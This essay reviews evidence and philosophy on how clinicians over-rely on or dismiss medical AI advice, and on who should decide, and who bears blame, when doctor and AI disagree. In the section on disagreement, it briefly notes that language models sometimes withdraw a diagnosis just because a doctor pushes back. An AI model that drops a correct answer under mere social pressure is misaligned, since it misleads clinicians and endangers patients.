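Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who received PreA's help from notes by those who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is weak evidence against occasional over-reliance, because a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis might write a note that looked much like any other.

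### Ignoring good advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite failure, rejecting correct AI advice, as algorithmic aversion. This can harm patients just as much, for example when a doctor rejects a correct cancer diagnosis and the cancer goes untreated.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is a commonly cited trial. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never received those suggestions. The trial did not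 measure which happened.

Even in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rejected good advice, giving a wrong grade about a fifth of the time when the AI had suggested the correct one. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly, but would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. They followed too many wrong suggestions and too few right ones, so a general warning to trust AI less would address only the first error.

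Strong and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of trust in AI. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or examined AI outputs more sceptically. In some studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system make an error, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

Ignoring a system can also be reasonable. Sánchez reports that only 12% of the alerts from the sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals were correct. A nurse or doctor would have had good reason to stop treating every alert as urgent, though she would then miss some real cases.

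### Skill after regular use

Reliance on AI might also weaken the skills that clinicians need to catch its errors. The main evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Hanhart and Zohar cite and Sánchez describes in detail. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

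The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they did not assign endoscopists or patients at random. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before, and three months is too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change in attention. The later trial is another reason for caution, because it found no decline after researchers withdrew the AI.

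Even if the decline is real, patients may be better off overall. In a separate trial with 685 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both effects occurred in one hospital, a gain of 14.4 points with AI and a loss of 6 points without it, overall detection would improve as long as endoscopists used AI in more than about 30% of procedures. Patients would be worse off if their endoscopist had no AI that day or if the AI missed their adenoma. Neither study measured deaths from cancer, so we can't estimate how many deaths the missed adenomas would cause.

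### What a remedy has to achieve

Any measure that makes doctors more sceptical may lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose such a measure reduces the share of wrong advice they follow from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct advice they follow from 95% to 93%. Assume, for simplicity, that a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the case right, and one who rejects correct advice gets it wrong.

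| Per 1,000 cases | System right 50% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the remedy prevents | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the remedy causes | 10 | 19 |
| Net effect | 90 fewer errors | 9 more errors |

A remedy that reduces errors in an experiment where half the advice is wrong can therefore cause more errors than it prevents in a hospital with a good system. It might still be worth using, for example if the prevented errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary scans. To make this tradeoff visible, researchers need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, which they often do not.

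### Training and explanations

We know little about whether training reduces over-reliance, although it is the remedy that experts recommend most readily. All 44 physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had completed the 20-hour course, and the flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether they would have done worse without the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, in which all 60 physicians had also received AI training.

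There is more evidence on explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

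| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 75–88% for the first | 63–80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

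The table does not support that conclusion well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when it produced it, and because radiologists then accepted more of its correct diagnoses. They accepted 94% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning closely. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the step-by-step version when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. An analysis of all the cases, adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, still favoured it.

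The ranked list did worst, with radiologists usually following its first item even when it was wrong. Doctors often recommend listing possible diagnoses to prevent premature conclusions, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. This evidence is limited because the study used only 20 cases, and GPT-4's wrong answers came from only four to seven of them in each format.

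Heat maps did better in a small simulation described in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. Six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms. In cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI's answer wrong, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of readings without explanations and about 17% with heat maps. Heat maps may have helped because a radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see whether there is anything in it. But six radiologists from one centre are too few to outweigh the known problems with heat maps. Sánchez adds that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same output.

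### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many experts advise clinicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's, but evidence that this prevents over-reliance is limited. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion article by the breast radiologist Pesapane, calls it the easiest available protection against anchoring.

Making a diagnosis before seeing AI advice did not reliably protect physicians from wrong advice in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 28 physicians each diagnosed five cases in three steps. They gave their own diagnosis, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from a language model, and revised it again after reading the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, while specialists did not. When the correct disease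 was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also accepted wrong advice after making their own estimates, though they had made those estimates weeks earlier.

Neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice first. The randomised trial that Hanhart and Zohar cite did, and found similar overall accuracy with either order. Spitzer and colleagues mention earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. If that holds for current systems, a clinician who decides first may resist wrong advice but also ignore correct advice. She would then need a way to settle disagreements with the AI other than defending her first answer.

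### Warnings, thresholds and colours

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested three safeguards to RSNA: showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of them.

Taib and colleagues want developers to change the system's threshold instead, giving priority to reducing missed cancers, because readers in their study dismissed many false alarms but overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. The simplest way to do this is to flag more areas, but that slows readers, who needed a median of 25 seconds for a case with no prompts and 34 seconds for one with four or more. In the aneurysm study, false alarms misled inexperienced readers, so a lower threshold could also cause more commission errors among trainees.

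Only one of the remedies has reduced the harm from wrong language-model advice in a randomised trial designed to test it. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) released the results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted serious errors into three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two things:

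- A reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests.
- An accuracy rating for each recommendation, as a number and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers obtained by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received the reminder and the colours scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss that flawed advice caused in the *NEJM AI* trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the comparison is rough.

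The physicians received both parts together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The colours seem more likely, since a reminder that ChatGPT does well on tests could just as easily increase trust in a wrong answer. Besides directing attention, the colours showed the physician three other models' assessments of the recommendation, which is closer to a second opinion than to a warning.

That second opinion may be less useful in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, and other language models could probably recognise many of them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light. A physician who has learned to rely on the colours could then be more confident in the error than if she had seen no colour.

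The effect on responses to correct advice is also unclear. The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so the 7.6-point gain could combine a larger gain on the flawed recommendations with a loss on the sound ones. Half the advice in the trial was wrong, and extra scepticism does less harm in that setting than when most advice is right. If a system is right 95% of the time, even a few red lights on correct diagnoses could cancel the benefit, so a hospital would need to know how often the colours are wrong before showing them to doctors.

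## Who should decide when the clinician and the AI disagree?

A doctor who is warned that an AI's answer may be wrong still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose she reads a chest X-ray as pneumonia and the system displays "cancer". She can accept a diagnosis she cannot confirm, or reject it without being able to say why it is wrong. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) argues that this puts the burden of proof on her. She should not ignore the output, because its purpose is to check her work, but she cannot argue with it. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) quotes a clinician who found this "very scary" and expected trouble whether clinicians followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

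### Two doctors can exchange reasons

When two doctors disagree, each can ask the other for reasons. If one says a shadow looks like cancer because its edge is irregular, the other can look at the edge again, mention the patient's fever or suggest a CT scan. One may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel regard the two doctors as epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge the question, and think each should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees.

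A doctor cannot discuss a disagreement with an image classifier. She could adjust its settings until the result looked sensible, but that would only confirm what she already believed. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that this doctor should not simply adopt her colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but his opinion would still be a good reason to order another test, and so is an AI's unexplained output.

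A language model can reply to a doctor's objections, but such models sometimes change their answers just because the user pushes back. A doctor who gets one to withdraw a cancer diagnosis has therefore learned little about whether the patient has cancer.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for hospitals that use AI as a second opinion. The physician in charge makes her own diagnosis first. She can proceed if the AI confirms it, but must ask another physician for an opinion if the AI contradicts it. The rule covers second opinions that patients or doctors request, and those that a programme requires for every case, as in German breast screening. It saves a second doctor's time in most cases and keeps responsibility with people. Kempt and Nagel would make an exception where no doctors are available, because the need for care then outweighs the worry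 about responsibility.

The rule depends on the doctor making her diagnosis before she sees the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might look at the AI's diagnosis first and make hers match. To prevent this, they suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after she has committed to a diagnosis. The software seems safer.

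Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because the doctor and the AI may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. Hirmiz replies that agreement is still useful, just as a couple who prefer the same wedding cake for different reasons should order it.

A simple calculation partly supports Hirmiz. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 85% of cases and the system about 95%. If each case is a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 1,630 of 2,000 cases and be wrong together in only 15, or less than 1%. But they will be wrong together more often if both rely on the same incomplete history. In the original X-ray story, the doctor and the system both concluded that the man had pneumonia, so the rule would not have brought in anyone else.

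Hirmiz also criticises the rule where it does apply. An AI is most valuable when it detects something that doctors have not learned to see, and in those cases the second doctor will probably make the same mistake as the first. The rule also treats trivial decisions the same as life-and-death ones. Under Hirmiz's alternative, the "rule of nudge", agreement between the doctor and the AI still counts as confirmation, but when they disagree the doctor should neither defer to the output nor ignore it. In a high-risk case, she might consult several specialists, try an explanation tool and report the output to researchers. This is more flexible than requiring her to call a colleague, but compliance is much harder to check, because a doctor could claim to have followed the rule of nudge after almost any decision.

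Kempt and Nagel say that their rule leaves two physicians confirming the diagnosis, but this is true only if the second physician agrees with the first. If the second agrees with the AI instead, the two physicians disagree, though they can now discuss why.

### When is a disagreement meaningful?

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, separate three kinds of conflict and illustrate them with three breast cancer patients:

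- **Mistake:** The doctor copies the wrong information about earlier treatment and plans a first treatment. The system correctly refers to the earlier one.
- **Malfunction:** The system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints.
- **Disagreement:** The system finds early cancer and the doctor does not, but neither has made an obvious error.

In the first two cases, the doctor should side with whichever party made no error. The third case is a meaningful disagreement only if she can understand how the evidence might have led to the system's answer. If she can, she must take that answer seriously and reject it only with reasons, as she would a colleague's opinion.

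Kempt and colleagues argue that the clinician should make the final decision, which they call a "prerogative to be wrong". They base this on her moral responsibility rather than on her knowing better. They worry that doctors who expect blame for contradicting a machine will stop proposing rare diagnoses, or will wait for the machine's diagnosis before giving their own.

These distinctions are clear in hindsight but harder to use at the time. The doctor sees only that her answer differs from the system's, and she cannot tell whether the system has detected an early cancer that she cannot see or has malfunctioned. Requiring her to understand the system's answer also excludes cases in which it has detected something real that nobody can yet explain. Her responsibility for the patient gives her a reason to decide carefully, but does not show that patients do better when she has the last word.

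### Hold firm, split the difference or defer

Philosophers have debated what people should believe when someone equally well informed disagrees with them. On the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defend, a person should give a peer's assessment the same weight as her own. If a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance of cancer and the AI's output is 50%, she would settle on about 30%. Thomas Kelly objects that what the evidence supports also matters, so someone who has assessed it correctly may hold more firmly to her conclusion. But a doctor who has misread the film usually feels that she has assessed it correctly too.

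A doctor and an AI are rarely peers. Hirmiz uses Kelly's definition, which requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence and equal in virtues such as intelligence and freedom from bias. The AI has processed far more data, but Hirmiz argues that it doesn't understand how facts about a patient relate to each other. For example, it might recommend opioids to a patient who is afraid of them after watching a friend struggle with addiction. Hirmiz concludes that the AI is neither a peer nor simply superior or inferior, because it is better placed in some ways and worse in others.

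Under Elga's more practical test, the other party is a superior if they are more than 50% likely to be right, given that the two disagree. In the example with 2,000 cases, the doctor and the system disagree on 370. The system is right in 285 of these, or 77%, and the doctor in 85. If she knows nothing else that bears on the case, she should defer. But the 77% is an average, and the system may do much worse when it lacks an important fact, such as the patient's weight loss.

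Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss two defences of deferring to the AI in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Bjerring and Busch think a doctor has an epistemic obligation to align her verdict with a superior system's, but worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens find it reasonable for a dermatologist to defer when she and an algorithm are similarly confident in conflicting diagnoses, because the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

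Pozzi and colleagues respond with a hypothetical 75-year-old who has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears bleeding. The doctor and the AI disagree only about treatment, and clinical guidelines do not settle the disagreement. A record of diagnostic accuracy would not settle it either, since the answer depends partly on which risk the patient would rather take. A compromise between a full dose and none is not obviously good treatment. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that people need not always resolve a disagreement by asking who has more authority, because both parties may be partly right, or both wrong.

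Some disagreements about diagnosis don't need to be settled either. In the earlier example, a follow-up scan was worth doing whenever the chance of cancer was above 2%. A doctor who believes the chance is 10% and one who accepts the AI's estimate of 50% should both order it.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

When someone does have to settle a yes-or-no question, a hospital can decide in advance how to do it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure much like the rule of disagreement:

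1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that judgement is final.

Unlike Kempt and Nagel's two physicians, the two people do not discuss the case. The procedure counts votes, so it works best when the voters make different mistakes. If p is each person's accuracy, m is the AI's accuracy and all their errors are unrelated, then:

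accuracy of the tree = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person chooses correctly. With p = 0.85 and m = 0.95, this gives 0.808 + 0.036 + 0.121, or about 96.5%.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Doctors' readings per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 85.0% | 1,000 |
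| Three doctors by majority, with the third reading only to break ties | 93.9% | 2,255 |
| AI alone | 95.0% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 96.5% | 1,185 |

The tree beats the AI here even though both doctors are less accurate than the AI, but it can easily lose this advantage. If the AI's accuracy rose to 98%, the tree's would be only 97.2%. Doctors also tend to find the same cases difficult. Suppose the second doctor is still right 85% of the time overall, but makes the same mistake in half of the cases that the first gets wrong. With the AI at 95%, the tree's accuracy then falls to about 92%, because the two doctors more often outvote the AI when it is right.

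Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining judgements from six existing datasets, two of them medical. The last column shows how much more accurate the tree was than a vote of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in images taken through a dermoscope, a skin magnifier | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Melanoma in other images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
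| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. In five of them, people's judgements were more like each other's than like the AI's, which is the problem with the second doctor in the example.

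The results may not carry over directly to a clinic. Nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie, and a real doctor might judge differently if she knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. The main comparison also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital could weight these errors differently by changing the AI's threshold. At the extremes, the AI calls every mole cancerous, so both doctors have to call a mole benign to clear the patient, or it calls every mole benign, so both have to call a mole cancerous before anyone treats it as cancer.

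Berger and colleagues say that the tree guarantees human agency and accountability because at least one person approves every final decision. It does ensure that a person reached the same conclusion, but that person may not be the patient's own doctor. If a second doctor agrees with the AI, the patient's own doctor has to treat him for a disease she does not think he has, or hand him over to someone else. The hospital should decide in advance which doctor will explain the diagnosis to the patient.

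### If the AI is better than the doctor

The case for letting AI decide alone has grown stronger as systems have improved. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold instead that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it.

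Emanuel and colleagues cite several comparisons of AI with physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

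None of these results shows what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer, so Emanuel and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results significantly worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Similarly, in the GPT-4 trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who could use it.

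This is serious evidence, but it has limits. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of it comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better. Two of the four also have financial interests in AI companies. According to Berger and colleagues, the AI usually advises a person, who then decides. Poor results from that arrangement do not show that every way of combining a person and an AI fails.

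Some evidence comes from real screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that compared three ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both were non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning the study ruled out a meaningfully lower detection rate. Adding a radiologist to the AI did not reduce detection here, though a full comparison would also have to count false alarms.

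But suppose the AI is more accurate than the doctor. In the example with 2,000 cases, a doctor who always overrode the system when they disagreed would make 300 errors, while one who always deferred would make 100. On average, the extra 200 errors would harm patients, whatever the doctor's intentions. Yet Hirmiz points out that if she always defers, the AI no longer assists her but replaces her, at least for diagnosis.

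Her third option is to override the system selectively. If she overrode it in 60 of the 370 disagreements and was right in 45 of them, the total would fall from 100 errors to 70. If she was right in only 15, it would rise to 130. When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, her overrides help patients only if they are right more than half the time. If an override only adds a scan that might find a cancer, a much lower success rate could be enough.

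A hospital can measure whether overrides help by recording each one, the reason for it and the eventual diagnosis. Overrides based on information the system never received, such as weight loss, may be right much more often than those based on a different impression of the same image. If doctors' overrides on some task reliably do more harm than good, the hospital should stop giving doctors the final decision on that task. Because the hospital would then have taken over the decision, it should answer for the result instead of asking a doctor to sign for a diagnosis she was not free to change. Doctors would still gather the history, recognise patients the system was not built for, and choose a treatment with the patient.

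### Changing who reads what

The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, avoided a contest between the radiologist and the AI by changing how many radiologists read each mammogram. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

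Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

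| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed the rate was not meaningfully higher with AI.

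Screening detected roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Early treatment may have helped many of the women with these additional cancers, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, and the figures don't show how many were of each kind. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, not deaths.

Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a hospital can give software a large role without losing accuracy. It did not compare the arrangement with AI alone or test whose decision should stand when the clinician and the AI disagree. The AI group received both the marks and the sorting, so both may have contributed to the benefit.

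A radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman or called her back by itself. But it determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. These women had one radiologist instead of two because of the software's score and a threshold that other people had chosen. If the software gave a cancer a low score, no second radiologist would have a chance to notice it. The remaining radiologist might also be less likely to see it, since the readers tested by Taib and colleagues missed more of the cancers that their AI had not marked.

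The people running the screening chose the rule, the software applied it, and one or two radiologists decided whether to call each woman back. If a radiologist missed a woman's cancer after a low score, she could ask that radiologist why the image looked normal, but she would have to ask the people who set the threshold why only one person had read it.

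## Does over-reliance excuse the clinician or add to the fault?

When a radiologist misses a cancer because the software did not mark it, the software helps explain her mistake but may not excuse it. If she had a duty to check the software, trusting it adds to her fault. But if the people who gave it to her should have expected her to trust it, much of the fault is theirs.

### Ignorance that does not excuse

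The doctor in the X-ray story did not know that her patient had cancer. If ignorance excuses only when the person is not to blame for it, we have to ask why she didn't know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off without realising that the gust lock is on. The lock holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground. If she is to blame for not knowing, for instance because she skipped her checklist, she is also to blame for the take-off. Philosophers call this tracing, which means following responsibility back from a moment when someone lacked knowledge or control to an earlier moment when she had it.

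The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier choice a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that what she does later is wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. His benighting act may have been throwing away the instruction booklet unread or ignoring a sign above the button. The doctor's might be missing the hospital's training or closing a notice about the system's weaknesses without reading it. No AI output was influencing her at that point, so automation bias would not excuse that choice.

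Babushkina reserves the word "accident" for harm that was nobody's fault and that nobody could reasonably be expected to foresee and prevent, so she does not apply it when somebody ignored available knowledge. She suggests that in such cases a clinician who fails to use what is known about the system could count as negligent, and a developer who fails to explain the system's limits to users could count as breaching responsible design.

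Her argument shows that somebody is at fault, but not who. That depends largely on what "available" means. A purchasing department with a month to decide can find an error rate in the appendix of a technical report, but a doctor with ten minutes for the patient probably can't.

### How far back can blame go?

Tracing blame to an earlier choice is harder if the person was also ignorant when she made that choice. Suppose the doctor missed the training because a colleague told her it was about billing software. To blame her for missing it, we would need to find an earlier fault, and so on. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy argue that she is blameworthy only if this chain ends with something she did while consciously believing it was wrong. Few doctors think "I ought to check this output, but I won't", so on this view we could rarely blame anyone for over-reliance.

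Most philosophers find this too lenient. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be blameworthy if she knows she might be doing wrong and goes ahead anyway. William FitzPatrick thinks the chain can also end with a vice such as overconfidence or laziness, if we could reasonably have expected her to do better given her abilities and circumstances. Levy objects that people don't see their own vices as vices, so from their own point of view they have no reason to correct them. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that the strict view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and bases responsibility on people's capacities instead.

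The strict view is especially implausible in medicine. Professional standards would do little for patients if they applied only to doctors who already felt they were doing wrong. But FitzPatrick's condition about circumstances also helps the clinician, because what we can reasonably expect of her depends partly on how the hospital organizes her work.

Another objection to tracing, from Manuel Vargas, is that in many apparent examples the person did not meet the epistemic condition at the earlier time either. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that a closer look at that condition makes the problem much less serious. The dispute is partly about how specific a person's foresight must be. A doctor who skips training cannot foresee that she will miss a particular patient's cancer, but she can foresee that some patient may be harmed. That should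 be enough, since training is meant to protect patients she has not yet met.

### When careful people make the same mistake

Tracing gives no grounds for blaming a doctor who attended the training, read the notice and still followed the wrong output. The experiments on over-reliance suggest there are many such doctors, since wrong advice misled even radiologists with long experience and physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

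An older experiment suggests that people can know a system is fallible and follow it anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students doing simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told those students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

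Students in a simulator have less at stake than doctors, and a common failing is not always excusable. Drivers who speed are at fault even when most others do it too, because they could slow down. But if most drivers miss a stop sign because it is hidden behind a tree, whoever maintains the road should have cut the tree back. Over-reliance is more like missing the hidden sign to the extent that people who know about it and try to avoid it still fail.

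*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot lowered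 the nose, which was the correct action.

Elish adds that the autopilot had worked as certified, but the certification covered only the software, not how pilots and software performed together. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Habli and colleagues identify the same problem in medicine. Once a clinician has to approve the output, she is part of the system whose safety needs testing. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch errors in its X-ray software, it needs to measure how often they catch them as well as how accurate the software is.

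*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a nurse who takes the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot has recommended a drug the patient should not have. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) raise a similar worry about clinicians in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, which a newspaper headline attributed to a "computer mistake". The operators could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. A doctor using diagnostic AI is easier to blame because she usually has the film in front of her, and people can say afterwards that she should have seen the tumour.

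Sometimes they will be right. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, and a doctor who had time, an earlier film and the freedom to order a scan had plenty of control.

### Ten thousand patients

Over-reliance can harm some patients even when the AI helps most of them. In a hypothetical hospital, the AI misdiagnoses 500 of 10,000 patients. Clinicians working alone misdiagnose 20% of patients, both overall and among those 500. With the AI, they accept every correct output but catch only 20% of its errors.

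| Patients misdiagnosed | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 9,500 the AI gets right | 1,900 | 0 |
| Among the 500 the AI gets wrong | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 |

The AI prevents 1,900 misdiagnoses and causes about 300 new ones, in patients whom the clinicians would have diagnosed correctly alone. It causes fewer new ones if the cases that are difficult for the AI are also difficult for people. If clinicians alone would have misdiagnosed half of the 500, the AI causes 150.

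Automated aids can improve people's overall performance and still lead them into errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI images. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid also did better overall, but they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

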